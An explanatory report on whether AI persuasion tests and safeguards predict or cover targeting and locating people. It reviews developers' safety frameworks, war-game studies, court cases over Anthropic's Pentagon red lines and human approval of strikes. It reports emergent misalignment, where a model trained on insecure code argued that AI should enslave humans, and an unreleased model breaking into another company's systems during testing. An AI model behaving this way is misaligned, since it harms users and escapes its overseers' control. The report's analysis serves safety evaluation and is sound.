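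Other research suggests that good generalisation is hard to achieve. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models given identical safety training can still adopt different values, depending on which description of good behaviour they studied beforehand. Two developers could therefore train the same refusals for propaganda and end up with models that respond differently to a request to locate a person.

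Training a model on one kind of harmful behavior can make it behave harmfully in areas the training did not cover. Betley and colleagues (2025), who called this emergent misalignment, trained GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. In conversations unrelated to code, the model then sometimes gave malicious advice or argued that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a security class, so it depended on the code's apparent purpose.

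A model trained on propaganda would not necessarily start to help with air strikes. Betley and colleagues found that their model still refused harmful requests more often than one trained to comply with them, so one kind of bad behaviour did not lead to every other kind. Their results still give developers a reason to be careful about training on narrow harmful tasks, and to check the model's behaviour well outside the subject of the training.

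Another approach is to remove dangerous knowledge from the model, so that it can't help even if its refusals fail. Developers of open-weight models have the most to gain from this, because they can't monitor or ban the people who download their models. But Shone and Dunlap examined several methods of "unlearning" hacking knowledge and found that most appeared to hide it instead of removing it. Someone with access to the model's parameters might be able to recover it.

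Even perfectly removing knowledge from a model would be of limited use against targeting. A model uses ordinary reading and reasoning to link two accounts, and knowledge of streets, dialects and sports teams to work out where somebody lives. A developer could delete facts about particular weapons without much loss to other users, but deleting the knowledge used for profiling would make the model worse at almost everything.

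### What broad filters cost

Since users may not reveal their purpose, a developer might block whole activities, such as identifying the person behind an account or working out where a photograph was taken. This would protect against both propagandists and targeters, but it would also stop much of the work that exposes them, such as the investigations by All Eyes on Wagner and Forbidden Stories. It would also block a rescue team trying to work out where a missing hiker took their last photograph, and researchers testing how easily AI can unmask people.

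Filters have the same base-rate problem as profiling. Suppose a model receives 1,000,000 requests to identify or locate someone, and 1,000 of those requests come from people who intend harm. A filter that blocks 90 per cent of the harmful requests and 2 per cent of the rest would stop 900 harmful requests and 19,980 legitimate ones, so only about 4 per cent of blocked requests would be harmful.

That precision would be appalling for a list of people to strike, but it may be acceptable for a filter. If letting a harmful request through did 100 times as much damage as blocking a legitimate one, it would be worth blocking any request with more than about a 1 per cent chance of being harmful. Blocking a legitimate request does much more harm to some users than to others. A journalist can complain, rephrase the question or do the work by hand, but a rescuer may not have time for any of these.

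The filter also burdens the same people repeatedly. Someone who asks a model to locate one holiday photograph would hardly notice it, but an investigative reporter might run into it every day. If the reporter then switched to an open-weight model, the filter would have driven away a legitimate user without improving safety. A determined propagandist or targeter could also switch.

Developers can reduce this problem by checking who the user is. Anthropic lets some people apply for access with adjusted safeguards, and its policy lists programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences but none for journalism, rescue work or research on surveillance. A programme for these fields would have to protect reporters who can't safely reveal their identity. It also couldn't treat a respectable employer as proof of good intentions, because the bird flu researcher had a credible institution and so would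 many analysts at a state security service.

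## Does a safety test for one use predict the other?

Nobody knows whether a persuasion test predicts targeting skill, because no one appears to have scored a range of models on both. The big developers' safety frameworks cover manipulation in some form but not conventional weapons, and tests that put models in military roles measure which targets the models select, not how well they can find or hit them. Unless persuasion scores predict targeting skill, a developer that tests only persuasion learns nothing about targeting.

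### What developers test for

Large AI developers publish frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model crosses a threshold, a level of ability they define in advance. If an ability has no threshold, no test result commits the developer to adding safeguards or delaying a release, even if the developer worries about that ability.

OpenAI tracked persuasion as a risk category until April 2025, when its updated *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped it. By then its recent models had reached "medium" risk for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI had previously said it would not release a model above medium risk (Fortune, 2025). It explained the change by saying that many of these risks need society-wide solutions, and that it would rely on usage rules and investigations of misuse. Experts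 were divided over the new framework, and thezvi objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI was downgrading or excluding key risks.

The revised framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. A risk must meet five criteria to be tracked. OpenAI says persuasion doesn't meet them, but doesn't say which ones it fails. The table applies all five criteria to both uses, and the verdicts are judgements.

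| Criterion | Influence operations | Finding and attacking people |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible: AI could lead to severe harm | Yes, though through many human decisions | Yes |
| Measurable | Partly; experiments measure opinions, not political damage | Partly; tests measure location errors and simulated hits |
| Severe: thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars lost | Doubtful for a single campaign | Doubtful for a single attack |
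| Net new: impossible with the tools of 2021 | Partly; long individual conversations are now cheap | Partly; states could already do it, small groups mostly couldn't |
| Immediate or impossible to remedy | Usually not | Yes, when people die |

On this reading, targeting falls short mainly on scale. OpenAI set a lower threshold in its later *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework's definition of severe harm includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The strike on the school in Minab killed about three times that many people. Yet the framework has no category for conventional weapons or for locating people. The closest is loss of control, which includes a model autonomously doing something that would be murder if a person did it, but not a model helping a user kill someone.

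The same document reintroduces influence operations under the heading of harmful manipulation. It sets graded risk levels for hacking and for chemical and biological weapons, but not for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. This is reasonable for influence operations, since a model's persuasiveness is weak evidence of whether its user has an audience. The argument is weaker for weapons software, which a user can keep running after being banned.

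Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has an exploratory threshold for manipulation. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, to a degree that could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. Google DeepMind recommends only moderately strict security for such models, partly because the harm would be slow and society could defend itself. The framework's other two misuse categories are hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It has no threshold for missiles, drones or finding people, though Google DeepMind says it keeps looking for other areas of severe risk.

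Anthropic has published tests of both finding people and guiding weapons, but publishing a score doesn't commit a company to anything unless the company has said what it will do at a given score. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for risk reports and outside review of them, and these would be a natural place to make such a commitment.

These lists may change soon. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI is revising its framework after one of its unreleased models broke into another company's systems during testing. OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do, so it was not monitoring it. A developer could make the same mistake with targeting if it assumed that a good result on some other test made a targeting test unnecessary.

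### Surveillance as the neglected danger

In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argue that the debate about dangerous AI has concentrated on largely hypothetical dangers involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They say it has neglected what armed forces already use AI for, namely intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance, even though civilians' lives depend on these uses now.

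Khlaaf, West and Whittaker also argue that focusing on the wrong risk leads to unsuitable rules. Limits based on the computing power used to train a model may suit a danger that only the largest models pose, but surveillance needs personal data, not the largest models. Commercial models train on a great deal of personal data, so an adversary could get help with targeting from an ordinary commercial product. They conclude that it may be necessary to keep military AI systems and personal data separate from commercial models.

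OpenAI's criteria give a company with limited testing staff a good reason to start with pandemics, because a pandemic could kill millions of people, while even a terrible air strike kills hundreds. But that is a poor reason to leave surveillance out altogether. The comparison also counts one incident at a time, whereas a targeting system can contribute to thousands of strikes.

OpenAI counts an outcome as new if a given kind of attacker could not previously have achieved it at that scale or cost. The danger would therefore be new if cheap analysis let a small militia do what once took an intelligence agency, despite the objection that states could find and kill people long before language models existed. Anthropic's point that high costs used to protect people supports Khlaaf, West and Whittaker here.

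Their proposed remedy, removing personal data from training, is weaker than their diagnosis. It would make facts about someone harder to extract from a model, but would not stop a user from giving the model a folder of that person's messages. Anthropic's location tests suggest that models work from the posts they are given, not from memorised facts about the people who wrote them. Testing what models can infer from data supplied by the user would address this danger more directly than rules about training data.

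### How models choose targets in war games

Rivera and colleagues (2024) had language models play rival governments in command of simulated armed forces and measured how far the models escalated a crisis. Drinkall's *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) adapted that simulation to record which targets models choose to bomb.

Each simulation was a 14-turn air conflict between six fictional nations, all played by the same model. On each turn, every nation chose three actions from a list of 30. Fifteen of the actions were strikes: five on military targets such as airbases, five on "dual-use" targets that serve both civilians and armed forces, such as bridges and power plants, and five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models, divided equally among the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

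| | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with any strike on a civilian target | 67% | About a third | 17% |
| Civilian targets struck per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use targets struck per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

In each simulation, six nations take three actions on each of 14 turns, for a total of 252 actions. If the models had chosen at random, about 42 of these would have been strikes on civilian targets and another 42 strikes on dual-use targets. All three models therefore struck civilian targets much less often than they would have by chance, and dual-use targets somewhat less often. But the laws of war forbid deliberate attacks on civilians, so the models should not have struck any civilian targets.

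The models differed mainly in how many of their simulations included attacks on civilians. Llama 3.1 had four times as many such simulations as Gemini 2.5, but in those simulations each model struck about five civilian targets on average. The differences in dual-use strikes were small enough to be due to chance, and the region made little difference to how often models attacked civilians.

Drinkall also estimated the civilian deaths from each type of civilian and dual-use strike by averaging the deaths in three real attacks of that type. The estimates ranged from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. The average for the strikes that models chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, an increase that a test of only one or two decisions would not have shown.

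These numbers depend heavily on the set-up. Strikes made up half the options, which may have made the models more aggressive than they would be in a real headquarters, as Drinkall acknowledges. He had no human players for comparison. The three models are also old, so the results are better evidence that models can differ in restraint than evidence of how current models behave.

More importantly for carry-over, the simulation measures willingness and judgement, not skill. To strike a hospital, a model only had to pick it from a list. It didn't have to find the hospital, tell it apart from a barracks or guide a weapon to it. A model that showed perfect restraint in this game could still write excellent guidance software for a user who hid its purpose, and a reckless model might lack the skill to hit even a stationary target.

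The game also doesn't show whether a model would obey an unlawful order, because nobody told the models to attack civilians. Mavi and colleagues (2025), whom Drinkall cites, tested this by giving models illegal targeting orders and measuring how often they refused. Drinkall argues that refusals are not enough, because many decisions in war fall into grey areas that explicit orders don't reveal.

Research on persuasion needs the same distinction between skill and willingness. Google DeepMind (2026) measures both how well a model's manipulation works on human participants and how readily the model tries it. The second measure can fairly be compared with restraint in a war game, because both concern willingness. The first measures skill, so it should be compared with skill at kinetic targeting.

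### Separate tests of one model

Before release, the developers of Apertus, a family of open models from Swiss public institutions, ran one test for information operations and another for "dual use and insurgency" (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026, *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*). The second test covers military knowledge that might help someone prepare an attack.

In the information operations test, the testers tried to get the Apertus 1.5 models to write social media biographies, posts and short articles in less widely used languages. None of the text evaded common free AI detectors. In the military test, neither the models nor copies with their refusals removed gave any useful information in the cases tried.

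Running separate tests was sensible, but the results can't show whether one predicts the other. Both tests are pass-or-fail judgements on closely related models, and the models passed both. Because the models are fairly weak, they would probably have passed whether the two skills were closely linked or unrelated. The tests also cover only part of each use. Text that a detector catches can still persuade readers who don't use one, and knowing about weapons is different from being able to link accounts or steer a drone.

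The Apertus results are more useful for separating willingness from ability. The smaller model refused 3.6 per cent of a set of borderline questions after the first stage of instruction training and 81.5 per cent by release. Over the same stages, its score on a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons barely changed, going from 51.7 to 53.4 per cent. Anyone can download Apertus and remove its refusals, so a test that measured only refusals would have made it look much safer than it is.

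Even a small change of setting can make a test result unreliable. Xu and colleagues tested models in five languages. In Serbian, the least well-resourced of the five, the models were less likely to refuse requests about weapons of mass destruction and less reliable at warning users about harmful health advice. If a result in German doesn't hold in Serbian on the same subject, there is little reason to assume that a result on propaganda holds for targeting.

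Apertus also shows the limits of the remedy in *Mind the Gap*. Its developers filtered personal information out of the training data and counted privacy as a risk they had reduced by design, but they report no test of whether the models can identify or locate someone from posts a user supplies.

### The missing test

A proper test would score many models on four skills: persuasion, profiling, locating people and guiding a weapon in simulation. Fifty models from a wide range of developers would be a reasonable start, and each should have the same tools, time and budget. The people profiled or located should be fictional or have consented. Evaluators should keep the weapons part in a closed simulator and publish scores but no software.

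Evaluators should first run the models with refusals switched off, so that a refusal doesn't count as a lack of skill. OpenAI already does this in its capability tests by using a version of the model that almost never refuses.

Persuasion is the expensive part to test because it needs human participants. At 1,000 people per model, the study would need 50,000 people, fewer than the largest persuasion experiments have used. That should be enough to distinguish strong persuaders from weak ones, but not to measure how much more persuasive each model becomes with personal data. The average gain was under half a percentage point, so measuring it would probably take tens of thousands of people per model. Account linkage is a much cheaper way to measure profiling.

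The next step is to remove the effect of general ability, which makes most scores rise together. Let *r* be the correlation between two skills, and *a* and *b* the correlation of each skill with general ability. The correlation that remains after holding general ability constant is:

remaining correlation = (*r* − *ab*) ÷ √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²))

Suppose persuasion and weapon guidance have a correlation of 0.7. If each has a correlation of 0.8 with general ability, the correlation between them after controlling for general ability is only 0.17. If each has a correlation of 0.6 with general ability, it is 0.53. A correlation of 0.7 could therefore mean that the two skills share almost nothing beyond general ability, or that they share a lot.

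Fifty models would be enough to detect a remaining correlation of 0.4 about four times out of five. Reliably detecting 0.17 would take nearly 300 models, or more if many came from the same few developers. The benchmarks also have to measure general ability well, because any part of it they miss will look like a special link between the two skills. Evaluators should repeat the analysis with coding ability held constant too, since guidance depends on programming.

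A real link might still be too weak to use for safety decisions. If two scores have a correlation of 0.7 and both follow a bell curve, a model in the top half on persuasion will also be in the top half on guidance only about 75 per cent of the time. At a correlation of 0.9, this rises only to about 86 per cent. A developer could use the first test to decide which models to examine sooner, but should not skip the second test just because a model scored low on the first.

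To find out whether improving one skill improves another, researchers could train one copy of a model on persuasion, a second on profiling and a third on the same amount of unrelated text. If the persuasion copy became better at locating people than the copy trained on unrelated text, the benefit of persuasion training would have carried over. The researchers would have to keep the trained copies secure, since the training might make them better at harming people.

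To compare safeguards separately, evaluators would test the same model with no safeguards, with only those built for influence operations, with only those built for targeting, and with both. In each case, they would make harmful requests related to both uses, some openly harmful and some disguised, along with legitimate requests from the same fields.

Suppose a model completes 90 per cent of harmful targeting requests without safeguards, 20 per cent with the targeting safeguards and 70 per cent with only the influence safeguards. The influence safeguards then cut completions by 20 percentage points and the targeting safeguards by 70, so about 29 per cent of the protection carries over. The legitimate requests are essential to this comparison because, without them, a filter that blocked everything would appear to carry over perfectly.

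| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Persuasion and guidance agree only as much as general ability predicts | A persuasion test gives no extra warning about weapons; developers should retest every dangerous skill when general ability jumps |
| Profiling and locating agree more than that, but persuasion and guidance don't | One set of tests for finding people can serve both uses; persuasion and guidance each need their own |
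| Persuasion predicts guidance even with general and coding ability held constant | A persuasion test is a useful early warning, and researchers should look for a shared cause, such as a training method |
| Training on persuasion improves profiling or locating | A company that adapts a model for marketing could make it better at finding people, so it should test the model again |
| Influence safeguards stop only openly harmful targeting requests | Refusals carry over, but hidden uses need monitoring and filters built for targeting |
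| Influence safeguards also stop hidden targeting requests, and legitimate ones still get through | One set of safeguards could protect against both uses |

The second and fifth results seem most likely, based on Anthropic's comparison of five models and on how Claude's refusals worked in the misuse cases, though neither source is strong evidence.

The main obstacle is access, since only the developer can provide a closed model with its refusals switched off. Researchers could begin with open-weight models, whose refusals they can remove themselves. They would need an easier guidance task than hitting a moving vehicle, because Kimi K3 almost never managed that. If every model scores near zero, researchers can't tell whether the two skills are correlated. Dropping a weight on a slowly moving target would separate the models better.

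## Do laws and human approval cover both?

No single law covers both influence operations and kinetic targeting. European rules restrict some manipulative AI and some political advertising but exempt military use. The law of armed conflict regulates attacks but not most propaganda. Profiling people before any attack may fall outside both sets of rules. Armed forces cite human approval as the safeguard for strikes, but approval is a weaker safeguard when software has already chosen the evidence, and it does very little to protect the audience of an influence operation.

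### Rules on persuasion

The European Union's AI Act (2024) bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

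Much AI persuasion would probably not meet these conditions. Making many factual claims, which worked best in the persuasion experiments, does not obviously impair the listener's judgement. A network of fake accounts fits the word "deceptive" better, but a regulator would still have to show significant harm, which is difficult when most known operations reach almost nobody.

The EU's rules on political advertising, which took full effect in October 2025, deal with profiling more directly. An advertiser may use personal data to target political adverts online only if it collected the data from the people concerned and they explicitly agreed to that use. It may not profile them using sensitive data, such as their religion, ethnicity or political opinions. Meta and Google stopped carrying political adverts in the EU rather than work under these rules.

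Personal data add so little to an AI's persuasiveness that the limits may protect voters' opinions less than supporters hope. The limits may be more useful for discouraging companies from building files on people's politics, since those files could also help someone find the people in them. But a covert operator won't ask for consent, and can post from fake accounts without buying adverts.

Platforms carry out most of the enforcement against such operators. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate, and several have their own rules against networks of fake accounts. Those rules are much easier to enforce than the AI Act's ban, because a platform can remove a network for faking its identity without showing that it persuaded or harmed anyone.

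### Rules on strikes

Most of the written rules on attacks are in the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977). The rule of distinction requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, and to cancel the attack if they were wrong about it. The United States and Israel never joined the protocol, but both accept that the basic rules bind every state.

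These duties apply whatever software a commander uses. What is "feasible" depends partly on the time available, so AI could arguably raise the legal standard if it cuts hours of staff work to seconds and leaves the commander more time for checking.

The protocol also requires its members to review whether a new weapon, or a new means or method of warfare, would break the law. A drone that picks its own targets clearly needs such a review. The need is less clear for software that only recommends targets, and less clear still for software that only profiles people. A review can also go out of date, for example when officers lower the threshold on a system such as Lavender.

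Directive 3000.09 sets US military policy on autonomous weapons. Its 2023 version defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must review many of these weapons before development and again before use. The directive does not ban such weapons or require a person to approve every strike. Because it is policy, not statute, the Pentagon can rewrite it without Congress.

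The law of armed conflict places few limits on persuasion. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions expressly allows ruses of war, including misinformation. But it forbids threats of violence whose main purpose is to terrorise civilians, as well as pretending to surrender in order to kill. Persuasion can also be unlawful if it encourages war crimes. In 1986, the International Court of Justice found that the United States had encouraged breaches of humanitarian law by giving Nicaraguan rebels a manual on psychological operations.

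### What falls between them

The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even when a private company does the work. The exemption therefore covers an army's AI systems for propaganda as well as those for missiles.

| Activity | EU rules on AI and political adverts | Law of armed conflict |
|---|---|---|
| A party uses personal data to target adverts at EU voters | Restricted | Does not apply |
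| An army spreads false messages in wartime | Mostly exempt | Mostly allowed |
| A company profiles people outside the EU for a foreign security service | Mostly out of reach | Does not apply unless the work is part of planning an attack |
| An army uses AI to rank people it might attack | Exempt | Applies to whoever plans or decides on the attack |
| An army strikes a person | Exempt | Applies in full |

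S2T's profiling system probably belongs in the third row. Privacy and human rights law may still protect the people profiled, but a regulator will struggle to act when the company, its client and its subjects are all in different countries. If an armed force later uses one of the system's profiles to choose a target, the law of armed conflict requires the force to verify the target but does not regulate how the company built the profile. The only protection for a person the software wrongly labelled may therefore be a check shortly before the attack.

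### Anthropic's two red lines

A supplier can try to fill the gap by contract. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how Anthropic tried this with the Pentagon and failed. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, on looser terms than the public. By January 2026, those terms allowed them to use it for foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The terms still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, and these two prohibitions became known as Anthropic's red lines.

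In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two red lines. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to include an "any lawful use" clause in all its AI contracts.

By then, US forces had captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, reportedly with some help from Claude through Palantir's software. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, a senior official said that an Anthropic executive had asked Palantir about Claude's role in a way that implied disapproval. Anthropic denied discussing specific operations with the Pentagon. The court order describes an incident of this kind without naming the operation. It treats it as undisputed that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon he had no objection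 to that use of Claude.

On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth told military contractors to end all business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next day, Emil Michael, the official who had written the memo justifying it, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

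The Pentagon's case is partly practical. The official who spoke to Axios said that both red lines have large grey areas, and that the military can't negotiate each use with a supplier or risk Claude unexpectedly blocking one. Michael told the court that Anthropic had proposed in December that the department phone it in real time to request an exception. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* makes an argument from democracy, that a company may decline the government's business but can't become part of military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

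Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that existing law did not anticipate what AI can do with data about Americans. Anthropic accepted that the military makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier.

Anthropic's argument about the law is the stronger answer to the "any lawful use" clause. A promise to obey the law adds protection only where the law already sets limits, and the law sets few on profiling foreigners. The Pentagon has a better point about who should decide, since voters can't remove a company's executives. That is a reason for Congress to write the limits, but it doesn't show that the military needs none.

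### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled in its favour on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. She also found that the law at issue in her court was written to address sabotage by adversaries, and that nothing suggested Anthropic would sabotage its own model. Her ruling struck down the designation under that law, Trump's government-wide ban and the order to contractors.

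On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which bars the military and its contractors from using Claude. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, the majority found that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over Anthropic's views on regulation.

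The rulings also emphasise different facts. Lin found that Anthropic can't see what the military asks Claude and can't change or switch off a model once the military has it, so the red lines were only promises in a contract. The majority in Washington pointed to restrictions built into Claude that had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Both accounts can be true, because a model can refuse a request without any contact with its developer. Lin noted that in one such incident a health agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem.

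At a hearing in May, one of the majority judges called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That concern applies to every large language model, so it is not a reason to single out Claude. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its rivals.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks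 a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Neither court had to decide whether Claude is reliable enough for autonomous weapons. If the Washington ruling stands, a supplier's restrictions will be a weak safeguard, because the Pentagon can exclude a company that insists on them and buy from one that doesn't.

### Targeting that the red lines allow

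Even if Anthropic had won everything it asked for, its two red lines would have left most of the targeting process open to AI. Neither covers propaganda. One protects only Americans from mass surveillance, and the other applies only to weapons that act without a person. AI could therefore profile foreigners and recommend whom to kill, as long as a person approved each strike.

In Scientific American's *How Anthropic’s safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon*, Peter Asaro, co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, argues that Lavender and The Gospel automate targeting but fall outside the strict definition of an autonomous weapon because a person approves their lists. He accepts that people who decide which targets on a list to bomb provide the kind of supervision campaigners want, but says that how thoroughly they vet the list is a separate question. Officers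 in Gaza who reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name would count as providing that supervision but would fail any serious test of vetting.

The meaning of the surveillance red line is also unsettled. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University told Scientific American that "whole armies of lawyers" are trying to interpret the phrase "illegal surveillance of Americans".

### How much an approver can judge

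Davidovic (2026), a researcher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* that human approval can become a formality long before a weapon is autonomous. She is concerned with language-model agents that combine drone footage, radar, intercepted messages and written reports into one picture of the battlefield. She says it is unclear how widely armed forces use agents for this, but she expects their use to spread because they suit the work.

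Four features make these agents useful, and in her view the same features push people aside:

- Initiative: the agent can send another drone for a closer look, and decides for itself when to consult a person.
- Interpretation: it makes sense of reports that are vague or contradict each other, in ways that are hard to inspect afterwards.
- Goal-seeking: it turns a commander's order into smaller goals and reorders them as conditions change, so it may drift from what the commander meant.
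- Memory: it draws on past events, so it may treat two situations differently even though they look identical to an observer.

She argues that human judgement counts only if it is part of the explanation of why an attack happened as it did. In her view, a force's choice of target depends mostly on the commander's aims and the data about possible targets, so if agents process both, the approver's decision explains very little.

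Davidovic answers the objection that people exercise judgement earlier, when they design and test the agent. She replies that an agent that keeps revising its plans soon produces outcomes too far from what its developers intended. She also answers the objection that people could supervise the agent as it works. She thinks it handles too much data for people to supervise without a second AI agent. They would then be judging whether the software was working properly rather than whether the target was lawful. She acknowledges that some researchers are comfortable with this arrangement.

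The third objection is that a person still makes the final decision. Davidovic compares this person to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because a police officer left out evidence of the man's alibi. The officer's choice of evidence explains the mistake, even though the prosecutor signs the papers.

The comparison with a human staff officer also exposes a weakness in Davidovic's argument. Commanders have always relied on evidence that their staff selected, and few people would say that this makes a commander's judgement meaningless. Her argument must therefore depend on how an agent differs from a staff officer. A commander can ask an officer what he left out and punish him for hiding it, but nobody can punish an agent, and its account of its own reasoning may be wrong. Better design could reduce some of these serious differences, for example by showing the approver the evidence that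 the agent discarded. Davidovic has shown that a signature is not enough, but she has not ruled out every form of approval.

An armed force could partly measure whether human approval works by planting false targets in an exercise and counting how many the approvers catch. The number of rejections alone wouldn't show this. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong. An approver who can't tell right targets from wrong ones, and rejects 125 more or less at random, leaves a list that is still about 10 per cent wrong. An approver with independent evidence might also reject 125, made up of 80 wrong targets and 45 right ones rejected by mistake. Only 20 of the remaining 875 targets, or about 2 per cent, would then be wrong.

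Davidovic considers a ban on these agents unrealistic. She recommends relying less on human approval, testing the agents more thoroughly, and adding limits that no language model interprets. Such limits are useful because an agent told to consult a person when it is unsure must still decide what counts as unsure.

### Approval in influence operations

Human approval is a weaker safeguard in influence operations than in targeting because the approver is normally the person running the operation. The exiled Iranian opposition network's approval committee, for example, did not protect the people the network was deceiving. A military officer has a legal duty to refuse an unlawful strike, but approving false posts is part of a covert propagandist's job.

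Approval can still help when the organisation answers to someone outside it. An elected government could require a named official to approve each influence campaign and report to parliament. The official could not read every post from 1,000 AI accounts, but could limit whom the campaign addressed and what it claimed.

European advertising law instead requires permission from the person being profiled. That is a better safeguard than approval by the profiler, because the person who bears the risk makes the decision. It can't work for strikes, or for any operation that depends on secrecy.

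### The UN talks

Human judgement is also central to the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. Davidovic quotes the draft text of December 2025, which calls for "context-appropriate human judgment and control" to ensure that these weapons comply with distinction, proportionality and precaution. The draft does not specify what form that judgement should take, and support is growing for counting decisions made before a weapon is deployed as part of it.

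The latest round of UN talks ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a commitment to binding rules. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), governments agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations on rules to prevent or limit machines killing without human control. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations to begin in 2026.

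Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the draft became weaker overnight. A clear majority had supported negotiating a binding protocol, but the talks work by consensus, so any one country can block an agreement. By two in the morning, the draft proposed only to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia still objected, and by half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but ABC News also reports that activists blamed Russia and the United States.

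A treaty limited to weapons that kill without human control would cover neither influence operations nor target lists that a person approves. Governments that want more could negotiate outside the consensus process, as others did for the treaties banning anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Russia and the United States joined neither treaty.
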